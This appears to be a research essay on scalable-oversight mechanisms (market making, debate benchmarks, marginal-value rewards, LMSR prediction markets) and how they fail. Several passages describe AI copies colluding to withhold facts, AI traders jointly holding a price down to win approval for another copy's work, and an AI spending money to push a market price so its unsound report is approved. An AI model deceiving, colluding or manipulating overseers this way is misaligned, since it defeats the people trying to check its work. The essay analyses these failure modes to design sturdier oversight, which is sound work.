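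The table gives the average change in accuracy from the model's first answer to its final answer for each family, in percentage points. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday dilemmas from online forums, and the two ETHICS tests cover basic moral intuitions and fairness.

| Test | GPT (5 models) | Qwen (7 models) | Llama (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
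| TruthfulQA | +2.74 | +6.08 | +5.00 |
| Scruples | +1.19 | +6.05 | +1.14 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +0.99 | +6.67 | +0.89 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.77 | +6.05 | +0.66 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.00 | +9.99 | −0.86 |

The results varied widely around the averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, 20 of them in the GPT and Llama families. The largest Llama model gained 16.96 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three gained about 1 point on average. Middle-sized Qwen models gained the most. The 14-billion-parameter version, for example, gained 20.08 points on the justice test. Gho and colleagues suggest that such models are capable enough to use the arguments and uncertain enough to benefit from them. They also report accuracy up to 8 points higher than with debate, though debate produced larger gains over its own starting point in some configurations.

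This is some evidence that exchanging arguments can improve a model's answers, at least in the Qwen family, but it is very weak evidence about Hubinger's proposal. The predictor and arguer were copies of one model, prompted but not trained for their roles, and no human judged anything. The predictor's task was to give the right answer, not to forecast someone's verdict. The researchers also instructed the arguer not to make up information, so the experiment didn't test whether the process can withstand lies, as Gho and colleagues acknowledge.

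The comparison with the first answer also leaves open whether the arguments caused the improvement, since a model that reconsidered its answer several times without them might have improved as well. The stopping rule is a loose test of whether predictions have settled, because 0.42, 0.55 and 0.60 would meet it even though they cross from no to yes. The proposal most needs an experiment that trains both models and then tests the predictor alone, but none seems to have appeared.

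### Measuring whether honesty pays

A better test would also need a better measure than accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates the problem with a judge who believes whatever an AI tells her. Today's models mostly tell the truth when they can choose which answer to argue for, so she would be right most of the time. In a trial on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. But she exercises no oversight, so a dishonest model could convince her of any false answer.

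Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what an AI earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for a false one:

$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it. In a separate run, the AI argues for the false answer, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge then gives the false answer. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes the AI with probability 0.8 when it is honest and 0.6 when it lies, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29. If the judge believes everything, the difference is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, so the AI gains nothing by being honest.

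Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list market making among the methods such a benchmark could compare, but their own trial covered only debate and some simpler arrangements. It used 100 school mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They scored it with a version of the measure based on squared errors. This version equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it can't exceed 2.

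| Arrangement | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| The judge answers without help | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one argument for one side | 1.23 |
| The judge questions an adviser who defends one side (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The judge did much worse with the adviser than with no help. Because the adviser had no opponent, the conversation mostly gave it more chances to mislead the judge. Market making also has only one arguer, so its results should depend heavily on whether later rounds expose errors made in earlier ones.

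To measure this, a researcher could run market making twice on each question, with the opening argument supporting the true answer in one run and a false answer in the other. Later rounds would proceed as usual. Suppose the overseer finally gives the true answer a probability of 0.85 in the honest run and the false answer 0.20 in the dishonest one. The difference in log probability is ln 0.85 − ln 0.20 = 1.45. If the later rounds failed to expose the falsehood and she gave the false answer 0.70, the difference would be only 0.19.

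The researcher would have to use the overseer's final probabilities for this, although the arguer's reward depends on how far the prediction moves. An ideal predictor would already predict those final probabilities, so neither opening argument would change its prediction. The arguer would earn zero in both runs, and a researcher who looked only at the arguer's rewards would see no difference between a perfectly trained system and the judge who believes everything.

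The measure relies on current models that are told to imitate a dishonest AI, and they may deceive less skilfully than an AI that was really trying to. It also averages over questions, but an overseer may care most about a rare lie that gets through. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst results as well as the average.

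## Paying for evidence by its effect on the final judgment

A scoring rule pays for a forecast. In the earlier example, the trader who recognised the copied report showed the overseer the source books because that made its bet pay off, but at a high enough price it would have earned more by hiding them. An overseer could instead pay for evidence according to how it changes her opinion. The informant then doesn't have to forecast anything, but the overseer has to decide when to measure the change and how to tell an improvement from a mistake.

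### Paying for each change of mind

Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* describes the simplest version of this scheme. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow a certain plan. She knows someone who has a lot of evidence but may want to mislead her. She can check that each piece he shows her is real, but not that he has shown her everything, so he could probably make a case for either answer by choosing what to show. Grace proposes that the buyer pay him every time she changes her mind within an agreed period.

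Suppose he is about to stop while she holds an answer that the rest of his evidence would overturn. He could collect one more payment by showing her the rest, so to earn as much as possible he has to leave her with the answer that all his evidence supports, though he may not need to show her all of it. He doesn't have to share her values or even understand them, so Grace thinks the scheme also works for questions about what she ought to do.

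The buyer could cheat by listening to the evidence and refusing to admit that it changed her mind. Grace suggests that she commit in advance to acting on her official answer, or to betting on it. The payments also have to exceed what the informant gains from her mistake. If a publisher would pay him $10,000 for a verdict of "original", he won't reveal the last piece of evidence for $100 per change of mind.

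A bigger problem is that the seller can increase the number of times the buyer changes her mind. Say he has 11 clues that a novel is plagiarised and 10 that it is original, all equally strong, and she says "plagiarised" whenever she has seen more clues for plagiarism than against. She changes her mind once if he shows her all 21 together, but 21 times if he alternates, starting with a clue for plagiarism. Alternating leads her to the same answer, but she pays 21 times as much and doesn't have a reliable answer until the end.

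According to *AI safety via market making*, Christiano gave up on the scheme because an informant who plans ahead will split the evidence into arbitrarily small pieces. The paper proposes a myopic arguer as the remedy. Another possible remedy is to change the payment formula. In the earlier example with 100 coins, the arguer earned more by revealing them one at a time because its reward was the distance the estimate moved. If the reward is the square of each movement, the arguer earns 25 on average whether it reveals the coins one at a time or all at once, so splitting no longer helps.

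But the squared payment makes it more profitable to choose what to show first. If 50 of the coins are heads, an informant can reveal all the heads, which raises the estimate from 50 to 75, and then all the tails, which brings it back to 50. He earns 625 each time, for a total of 1,250, though the buyer's estimate is the same as when she started. Squaring is a natural formula to try because the square of the movement is how much the buyer thinks her squared error has improved, judged by her new estimate, but she first makes this judgment when she has seen only the heads.

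### The fact that the seller leaves out

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that a seller can exploit this without splitting. Their example is abstract but can be applied to the novel. A buyer puts the probability of plagiarism at 0.1. The seller knows that five chapters follow a forgotten book scene by scene, which would raise the buyer's estimate to 0.4, and that both books retell the same folk tale, which would then lower it to 0.2.

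The buyer values information by how much it improves her logarithmic score. If she moves from an estimate of r to r′, and p is the probability she uses to judge the move, the improvement is

$$V_p(r \to r') = p\ln\frac{r'}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-r'}{1-r}.$$

A buyer who pays immediately can judge only by her new estimate, so p = r′. The last column of the table shows the result if she waits until both facts have been revealed and judges by her final estimate of 0.2.

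| What the seller reveals | Change in the estimate | Paid at once | Judged by the final 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first fact only | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Both facts | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A seller who is paid at once earns seven times as much by leaving out the folk tale. If the evidence is judged at the end, the first fact alone does harm, because someone who knows both facts would consider 0.4 further from the truth than 0.1 was.

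A shrewd buyer might work out what the seller left out. In the paper's example, if the second fact had turned out the other way, it would have raised her estimate to 0.5, and the seller would have earned 0.51 by revealing it. So if she knows that he has checked for a common source, she can infer what he found from his silence. The omission misleads only a buyer who doesn't know there is more to ask about, but an overseer who knows less than the AI will often be in that position.

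Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh wrote the example to criticize the Information Bazaar, an existing design for selling information. Information is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge it without seeing it, and once she has seen it she has no need to pay. In the Bazaar, a language model reads the offers for her, selects the ones worth buying and passes on only those. But a model that has read the first fact still has no information about the second.

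Their remedy for such markets is to let the language model ask other sellers for information about the offers it is considering. A second model inspects what those sellers offer and can ask for more information, down to some fixed depth. The models also have to pass on everything they buy. Suppose someone can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice, and one seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic. The model asks about that offer, and another seller points out that boiling removes the toxins. If the model uses this fact to decide what to buy without passing it on, the best it can do is buy the warning, and the person eats rice. Passing the fact on leads the person to eat boiled legumes, which are healthier than rice.

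Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other in which she has to pay for the information she uses. The proof assumes she draws perfect conclusions from whatever she reads. They don't recommend the protocol for training AI models, because it suits sellers who already have the information and can retrieve it easily, whereas a model in training has to put effort into generating it.

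### Rewards that wait until everything is in

For training they propose the marginal-value mechanism. A copy of the model gives the overseer some information to help her with a decision. A second copy, which knows everything the first one knows, can add to this or correct it, and then a third, until a copy expects to gain nothing by adding more. After each contribution, someone records what the overseer would do if she had to decide at that point. At the end, she looks back with all the information she has received and estimates how much better or worse each contribution made her decision. In symbols, the reward for contribution n is

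$$R_n = E\bigl[U(a_n) - U(a_{n-1}) \,\big|\, \text{everything revealed}\bigr] - c_n,$$

where $a_n$ is the action she would have taken after n contributions, U is how good an action turns out to be for her, and $c_n$ is the cost of the information. If the decision is which probability to state, and the information is free, the reward is $V_p$ with her final probability as p. This is also what a trader would receive in an LMSR market with b = 1 that settled on her final probability, except that here the price is always her own current belief.

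In the example of the two facts, suppose the first copy reveals only the copied chapters. The second copy can then earn 0.09 by mentioning the folk tale, which leaves the first copy with −0.05. The first copy does better by revealing both facts itself, which earns it 0.04 and leaves the second copy with nothing useful to add.

These rewards also telescope like the payments in a market scoring rule, so a model earns the same total whether it delivers its evidence in 21 pieces or all together. And a model loses reward for a misleading argument if a later copy exposes it, whereas the arguer in *AI safety via market making* still earns a reward for a misleading argument that moves the prediction.

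Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's main theorem describes how the copies behave in equilibrium, when each responds as well as possible to those that follow. The first copy says something that no later copy can profitably add to, and all the others stay silent. If several statements meet this condition, the first copy chooses the one the overseer values most when she sees it.

The intuition behind the theorem is that the first copy could always make the later contributions itself. Because the rewards telescope, it would then collect the later copies' rewards as well as its own. The later copies contribute only when they expect to gain, so taking over their contributions can't leave the first copy worse off. The first copy can also leave an objection unanswered if every copy can predict that the objection would fail, since a copy that raised it would lose by doing so.

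The number of copies must have no fixed limit. With a known limit, the last two copies could agree not to mention the folk tale and split 0.31. That agreement is risky if a third copy could always be added and earn 0.09 by mentioning it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect this risk to prevent collusion. Their argument would be more convincing if the mechanism used different models instead of copies of one model, which may all make the same decision about whether to mention the tale.

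Christiano had used a new informant for each round in *Adversarial collaboration*, an early blog post that grew partly out of discussions with Grace. In the post's scenario, an employer hires people much smarter than herself to design something she can't test safely. One team proposes a plan, and another earns its reward by convincing her that the plan is bad. If she rejects it, she hires a new team for the next attempt, so that nobody profits from having an earlier plan rejected.

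The post also considers when to reward the first team. The employer could pay for a plan that sounds good to her at first, and leave the critics to find its flaws. This may take many rounds, because the first team has no reason to fix flaws that are hard to spot. Or she could pay only for plans that survive the critics, as the marginal-value mechanism in effect does. Christiano preferred the first option if it works, because a team that has to survive criticism may design a plan whose problems the critics can't explain to her.

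This objection applies to the marginal-value mechanism too, even though all the copies have the same information. A later copy may know that a picture of a cat contains a hidden message but be unable to show this to the overseer, who would then reward the first copy for the picture. Rewarding first impressions, however, would give the first copy its 0.31 for presenting only part of the evidence. If the critics can explain most flaws, it seems better to penalize the first copy for them.

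### When a fact settles the question

The first copy in the example reveals the folk tale only because another copy would otherwise do so. If somebody eventually finds out whether the novel was plagiarised, the overseer can use the answer to score the change in her belief, and she no longer needs a rival copy. A seller who knows both facts knows that the true chance is 0.2, so he would lose 0.05 on average by revealing only the first fact, even if nobody else mentions the folk tale.

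Conitzer worked out payments of this kind in 2009, for a prediction market in which informants report their evidence and the mechanism computes the probability. Once the outcome is known, the mechanism rewards the informants according to the score. Conitzer compares five rules for dividing the credit when several people report. One pays everybody the full score of the combined information, so an informant who reports nothing earns as much as the rest. The table applies the other four to two informants who together know the answer, with b = 100 and an opening probability of 0.5.

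| What each report earns | Both know the same decisive fact | Each has seen one coin, and the question is whether the coins differ |
|---|---|---|
| Its improvement on the opening probability, ignoring other reports | 69.3 each | 0 each |
| Its improvement on the reports before it | 69.3, then 0 | 0, then 69.3 |
| The average of the second rule over every possible order | 34.7 each | 34.7 each |
| Its improvement on everyone else's reports together | 0 each | 69.3 each |

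The first rule pays twice for the same fact and nothing for the coins, although the two coins together settle the question. The second and third rules always pay exactly what the combined information is worth. The last of the four rules gives the strongest protection against lying. As long as the other informants are honest, an informant does best by being honest, even if he already knows what they will report.

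Conitzer proved that the last rule is also the only one with both of these properties. A lone informant earns exactly the improvement in the score. And a report earns the same as its first half plus what its second half would earn if other people had already reported the first, so an informant gains nothing by splitting it. But the rule would be a poor choice for copies of one model. The copies all have the same information, so each one's report adds nothing to the others', and none of them earns anything. The marginal-value mechanism resembles the second rule, which at least pays the first copy that reports.

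To run any of these rules, the overseer has to know what probability each report implies. Conitzer's practical version leaves this to probability agents, who have no inside information but can judge what such information means, like a retired campaign worker. The reports come from information agents, who have relevant facts but may be bad at turning them into numbers, like a friend of a candidate's staff who has noticed that the staff are highly motivated. After an information agent reports in ordinary language, each probability agent gets a turn to adjust the price by trading in a market scoring rule, and then the next report follows.

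After the election, the mechanism pays each information agent for the price change that followed its report. If the report about the staff raised the candidate's chances from 0.50 to 0.60, the agent who made it earns 18.2 if the candidate wins and loses 22.3 if the candidate loses. An agent whose report fools every trader still loses money on average if the report moves the price away from the true chance. Conitzer gives the full procedure but doesn't analyse how information agents and traders would behave in it.

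This protection disappears when the overseer's final judgment replaces the election result. If she decides at the end that the staff were motivated and the candidate was excellent, the report is rewarded even if she is wrong. But for a question such as whether a research plan is sound, she may have no better basis for the reward than her own judgment.

### A true point that costs too much to defend

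Ideally, a mechanism for overseeing AI would lead the model to give the overseer the information that is best for her, given everything the model knows. The marginal-value mechanism doesn't always do this, even if the overseer reasons perfectly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample in which one cheap argument keeps a true and useful point from coming up.

An editor has to publish or reject a novel. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, and she initially intends to publish. The novel is plagiarised, and the copies of the model know this, but they can't tell her everything they know. They have three points to choose from.

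| Point | What the editor would do after hearing it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five chapters follow a forgotten book | Reject | Almost nothing |
| Both books retell a folk tale | Publish | Almost nothing |
| No recorded version of the tale contains these scenes | Reject | 100 |

It would be best if the first copy made the first point and the exchange stopped there. But if the first copy makes that point, the second copy mentions the folk tale and earns 1, because on the evidence so far it appears to have saved the editor from a mistake. The first copy loses 1. A third copy could correct this by searching the archives, but it would spend 100 to earn 1. The first copy foresees this and says nothing, so the editor publishes a plagiarised novel.

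The outcome depends on how the cost of the defence compares with what is at stake. If the right choice were worth 150, the third copy would gain 50 by searching the archives. The second copy would then lose 150 by bringing up the folk tale, so the credible threat of a search would be enough to keep it quiet. The first copy could make its point safely, and nobody would have to pay for the search.

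This suggests that the mechanism goes wrong only when the mistake is small compared with the cost of correcting it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove something of this kind. If K is everything the model knows, $x^*$ is what the first copy says in equilibrium and V(x) is the value to the overseer of hearing x, they want a guarantee of the form

$$E[V(x^*)\mid K] \;\ge\; \max_x E[V(x)\mid K] - \varepsilon,$$

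where ε is some measure of what it costs to defend the right information. They have neither proved this nor worked out what ε should be. In the counterexample the editor loses 1 and the defence costs 100, which fits the conjecture but is a very easy test of it. A harder case would be a long dispute in which each reply is cheap but there are thousands of them. If ε is the total cost of all the replies, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that researchers could also use such a bound to compare different methods of oversight.

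A more basic limitation of the existing theorem is that its overseer can't really be fooled. She treats a copy's false statement as evidence that the copy chose to make it, and she knows exactly how often such statements are true. A human overseer doesn't know that about a new AI model. If she trusts the model too much, her final judgment will be wrong, and so will all the rewards she calculates from that judgment. The theorem also describes an equilibrium without showing that training would reach it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server for the protocol that buys information, but they didn't train a model with the marginal-value rewards.

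## Thin markets and distorted prices

Traders can always trade with the LMSR, so anyone who knows something can act on it. But the sponsor's money doesn't create knowledge. If nobody has checked whether a novel is plagiarised, the price in a subsidised market on the question will stay where it opened or reflect somebody's guess.

LMSR markets seem to depend on a few informed traders. Galanis cites Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), who studied real LMSR markets and identified the informed traders from their trading behaviour alone. They were a small minority, and only they earned the profits that informed traders should earn in theory. Markets with informed traders forecast better than those without.

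The magazine Asterisk (2026) describes a thin market whose forecast was far off. In 2021 the American exchange Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which averaged $8,000 of trading each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the market on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 for the week ending 28 December was trading at 3%, but cases did exceed that number.

More trading doesn't reliably make prices more accurate. In one analysis of thousands of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, those with more trading were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days, which about a quarter did. This may be because popular markets attract people who bet for entertainment and experts take time to arrive, or because a few people supply most of the money.

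### What the subsidy has to pay for

Suppose that checking a novel for plagiarism costs $2 and gives the right answer 80% of the time. The result moves the price from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, and both moves earn 0.193b on average. A trader who cares only about money will run the check only if

$$0.193\,b \ge 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b \ge 10.4.$$

With b = 10.4, the sponsor risks b ln 2, or about $7.20, per question, which is about $72,000 for 10,000 questions. The sponsor would pay that much only if traders discovered the truth about every novel. If each market attracts only one check, the sponsor pays $2 per question on average, or $20,000 in total.

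A second independent check earns less, because the price already reflects the first one. To attract more checks at $2 each, the sponsor has to raise b.

| Independent checks per question | Smallest b | Average payment per question | Most the sponsor can lose on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | $2.00 | $72,000 |
| 2 | 15.8 | $5.05 | $110,000 |
| 3 | 21.6 | $8.91 | $150,000 |

Three checks cost the traders $6, but the sponsor pays $8.91 for them. If the sponsor sets b high enough to attract the third trader, it overpays the other two.

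Looking for rare flaws costs more. If only one novel in 20 is plagiarised and the market opens at 0.05, the same check moves the price to 0.17 or 0.01 and earns 0.039b on average. The sponsor needs b = 51, about five times as much as before, because most suspicious results will be false alarms.

A sponsor can pay for a single check more cheaply. Wang and Yu show that a forecaster's reward for gathering information depends on how sharply the scoring rule's convex curve bends near the opening probability. They cite Hartline and colleagues (2020), who proved that when payments have fixed limits, a V-shaped curve with its point at the opening probability gives the strongest incentive. When the market opens at 0.5, this amounts to an even bet. A trader who stakes $3.33 on the result of the check expects to earn 0.8 × 3.33 − 0.2 × 3.33 = $2, and the sponsor risks $3.33 instead of $7.20.

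The drawback is that the bet shows only whether the trader's probability is above or below 0.5, so a trader whose probability is 0.51 makes the same bet as one whose probability is 0.99. The best curve also depends on what the check might find, which the sponsor may not know. Wang and Yu report that the logarithmic rule performed well in simulations of that situation.

### A liquidity parameter that grows

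The sponsor also has to consider how easily people can move the price. The next table assumes that the market opens at 0.5.

| b | Price after someone spends $5 on one side | Average earnings from an 80% accurate check | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | $0.19 | $0.69 |
| 10.4 | 0.69 | $2.00 | $7.20 |
| 100 | 0.52 | $19.27 | $69.31 |

A trader acting on a hunch can push the price almost to certainty with $5 when b is 1, but even a well-informed trader can hardly move it with $5 when b is 100. The sponsor has to choose b before knowing how many people will trade, a choice market designers have called a black art.

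Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) designed a version of the LMSR that adjusts b as trading proceeds. It uses the same cost function, but b is now proportional to the total number of shares:

$$b(q) = \alpha \sum_i q_i.$$

The sponsor chooses α and a starting number of shares. Suppose α is 0.02 and the market opens with 25 shares of each kind that belong to nobody. Then b starts at 1 and the sponsor can lose at most 69 cents. After traders have bought 1,000 shares, b is 21, so the price is much harder to move.

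This flexibility has a cost. *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020) summarises a proof by Othman and colleagues that no market maker can have all three of these properties:

- The cost of reaching a given set of holdings doesn't depend on the order of the trades.
- One share of every outcome costs exactly $1 in total.
- Prices move less when there has been more trading.

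The ordinary LMSR lacks the last property. The new version does not fix the total price at $1. In the example, a "plagiarised" share and an "original" share together can cost up to $1.03, so the prices are slightly too high to read directly as probabilities. The excess can also give the sponsor a profit when trading is heavy and balanced. If traders buy 500 shares of each kind, the sponsor collects $513.86 and pays out $500.

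This design suits a sponsor who runs many markets and can't predict which will be popular. It is less useful for an overseer, whose questions will mostly be unpopular. The sponsor in the example can lose at most 69 cents, so a trader would spend $2 on the first check only if uninformed traders were also likely to lose money. If only one trader will examine a question, the overseer has to set b according to the cost of examining it.

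### Whether $10 is enough

Vitalik Buterin claims that AI could lower this cost enough to make markets with $10 of trading informative. *Info Finance*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes more of his reasoning. Most questions don't attract enough naive traders for skilled ones to profit from, so a sponsor may have to provide the profit. Buterin expects AI to do the analysis so cheaply that a sponsor could subsidise millions of small markets.

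With the liquidity parameter b set to 10.4, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 costs $9.53. So $10 of trading in a market may come from a single trader who ran one $2 check and acted on the result. If the check cost 2 cents instead, b could be about 0.1, and the sponsor would risk only about $720 on 10,000 questions.

Some evidence also suggests that cheap AI traders can trade well. The Asterisk article, whose author runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that the company entered AI traders in a play-money market in January 2024. They used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which are very weak by current standards, and still outperformed most of the human traders. This is a company's account of its own product, but it would be surprising if newer models did worse.

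The claim is much weaker for the questions that matter most in informed oversight. A forecaster can often do well by weighing public evidence better than others, but someone asking whether an AI copied a forgotten novel may need one particular fact, and there may be no $2 check that finds it. Buterin's argument works when a cheap and fairly reliable check exists, but it doesn't show that one exists for every flaw an overseer worries about.

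### Ten copies of one trader

Adding more AI traders may not compensate for one that is unreliable. If ten copies of a model run the same check on the same novel and get the same result, the first copy moves the price to 0.8 and the other nine have no new information to add.

The price becomes more distorted if the copies treat each other's trades as independent evidence. Each copy then multiplies the odds by 4, so ten trades bring them to about a million to one, even though all ten copies rely on the same check, which is wrong one time in five.

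Most traders fall somewhere between identical and independent. Suppose N traders are equally accurate, and their errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are the same. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average from this many independent traders:

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation ρ between traders' errors is 0.5, ten traders provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand provide slightly less than two would. If ρ is 0.8, ten traders provide only as much as 1.2. An overseer with money for more traders should usually spend it on different models or on different evidence for the same model.

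Copies of one model can still be useful if they read different documents. When they reach different conclusions by chance, averaging also removes some of the random error, but it can't remove an error that comes from the model's training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests that AI systems' work may be more correlated than human work because the systems share weights, data and training methods. It also warns that people who misjudge these correlations can reach a badly wrong conclusion about safety even if each piece of evidence is sound. The ten Llama traders described earlier, which tended to fail together on hard questions, are a small example of correlated errors.

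Copies also weaken the incentive to gather information. If all ten spend $2 on the same check, only the first to trade earns anything. Each has a one in ten chance of being first, so it expects to earn 20 cents and would do better not to run the check. The overseer could avoid this waste by assigning each question to one copy, but then no other trader would watch that copy's trades.

### Traders that learn to collude

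AI traders may also cooperate when the designer wants them to compete. Galanis cites Dou and colleagues (2025), who simulated markets with trading programs that used reinforcement learning. The programs learned to collude, which made the market less efficient.

This finding may not carry over fully to the LMSR. In a stock market, informed traders make money from people who trade for other reasons. They can keep earning for longer if they all hold back, because if they competed to use their information, the price would soon reflect it and the profits would end. In an LMSR, however, the traders' total payment depends only on the opening and final prices. A group trying to maximize this payment would eventually move the price to the probability that its combined information supports. It might delay doing so, but it would gain nothing by leaving the price wrong at settlement.

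That protection depends on the traders acting only to maximize their market payouts. Suppose the ten copies all trade to get the overseer to approve work by another copy of the same model. They may then accept losses together to keep the price of "judged unsound" low.

### The case for welcoming manipulators

Price manipulation means trading to move a price away from what the trader believes. Politicians have long bet on themselves to make their chances look better, for example. It seems obvious that this should make prices less accurate, but Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that it can do the opposite. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

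1. A manipulator wants the price to be near some target and is willing to lose money to get it there.
2. The other traders know that the manipulator is active and have a rough idea of the target. If they expect him to raise the price by five points on average, they allow for those five points when they trade.
3. They can't predict the target exactly. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading affects the price in the same way as trades by people who have no information.
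4. Uninformed trading is profitable for anyone who knows the right price.
5. When knowledge is more profitable, traders spend more on acquiring it, and prices become more accurate.

The economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model, which they adapted, shows how the last two steps work. One informed trader trades among people who trade at random. On average, the informed trader earns half the standard deviation of the random trading times the standard deviation of the contract's value. (The standard deviation measures how far something typically is from its average.) If these are 100 shares and 20 cents, the informed trader earns $10 on average. If a manipulator raises the standard deviation of the random trading to 200 shares, that doubles to $20.

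Now suppose the information costs $15. Someone buys it only if the manipulator is present; otherwise, the price reveals nothing new. The manipulator adds noise, but this doesn't make the price less accurate in this model, because the informed trader responds by trading twice as much.

*Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, states two of the assumptions: traders are indifferent to risk, and they can choose how much effort to put into gathering information. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that if almost anyone can trade, he expects a real-money market to become more accurate as more wealthy people are known to want to manipulate it.

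Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested part of this in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. They paid some traders extra for higher prices. These traders made higher offers, but the others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. Oprea, Porter and colleagues ran a second experiment, reported in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, in which they asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from its market price alone. Prices improved these forecasts even though they reflected only part of the traders' information. The researchers then gave some traders a stake in what the outsiders predicted, and these traders did try to manipulate the price. Hanson counts both experiments as confirming the theory.

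These results are good evidence that informed traders can resist a manipulator they know about. They are weaker evidence for the last step of the argument, because the experimenters gave the traders their information, and the main question in a thin market is whether anyone will pay to become informed.

### Five points that lasted two months

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where users create and settle their own markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought shares to raise the price by five percentage points in the first group, lowered it by five points in the second, and left the third alone.

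The researchers then compared the average price in the markets they had pushed up with the average price in the markets they had pushed down. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have disappeared.

| Time since the trade | Gap between the two groups, in percentage points | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10.0 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
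| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The last row includes markets that had already settled. Among those still open, traders had undone 41% of the push.

Economists had mostly expected prices to recover quickly from manipulation. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded in 2004 that manipulation had little visible effect beyond a short transition. In a 1998 study, Colin Camerer placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racegoers may largely agree on what the odds should be, which would make the odds harder to shift.

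Traders had little reason to correct prices in the markets Rasooly and Rozzi studied. They excluded any market where their trade to move the price would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2 in donations to charity. At a price near 0.5, a $2 trade that wrongly moves the price by five points loses only about 10 cents on average, so a trader who was certain of the right price could have earned only about that much by reversing it.

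Traders also couldn't tell whether the push came from someone with information. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged from 0 to 1. The traders undid only about 40% of a push from 0.50 to 0.55, because none of them would risk enough money to reverse the rest. When the traders took their beliefs entirely from the price, they undid none of the push.

The results for different kinds of market fit this explanation:

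| Kind of market | Share of the push undone after 7 days | Share undone in the other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Same question also on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Some trading in the 24 hours before the push | 51% | 19% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |

Traders who could see a forecast on Metaculus had an independent reason to doubt the Manifold price. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign markets to these categories at random, and because the differences for Metaculus and number of traders are only marginally significant.

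The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. This time they moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders reversed much of the change within six days, but a gap remained on every day the researchers measured. Prices may have corrected faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

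The laboratory experiments and the Manifold experiment don't really contradict each other. Correcting a price takes a trader who has better information, enough money to move the price and a reason to check it. The laboratory traders had information and were already watching the market. The traders on Manifold didn't know that anyone was manipulating prices, and most had little to gain by investigating.

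For an overseer with thousands of small markets, Manifold is probably the better guide. AI traders could check every price with little effort, which might help a lot, but automated programs already did much of the trading on Manifold, and the effects of the price pushes persisted. In Galanis's experiment, a wrong opening price had no detectable effect on average, but the AI traders' combined signals were enough to determine the answer.

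Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, since they traded only once in each market and a real manipulator could keep trading. But they suspect that a very large price change would look less believable and might not last as long.

### What an AI would pay to move a price

Suppose an AI has written a research report, and informed traders put the chance that the overseer would judge it unsound at 0.8. The overseer approves reports without further study if the market price of that outcome is below about 0.2. The AI agrees with the traders but wants its report approved.

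Moving an LMSR price from an honest p to a false r costs the manipulator b times the relative entropy between them. Here that is

$$b\left[0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right] = 0.832\,b.$$

With b = 10.4, the AI can expect to lose $8.65 and can't lose more than $14.42. If approval is worth more than $8.65 to it, the push is worthwhile unless someone reverses it in time. (The AI bears this loss only if the market may still settle on a real verdict, so the overseer has to include approved reports in her random audits.)

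The sponsor could make manipulation more expensive by raising b, but this quickly becomes unaffordable. If approval were worth $1,000 to the AI, b would have to be about 1,200. The sponsor would then risk about $830 per question, or $8.3 million on 10,000 questions. A subsidy large enough to pay for a $2 check gives almost no protection against a trader with a large outside interest.

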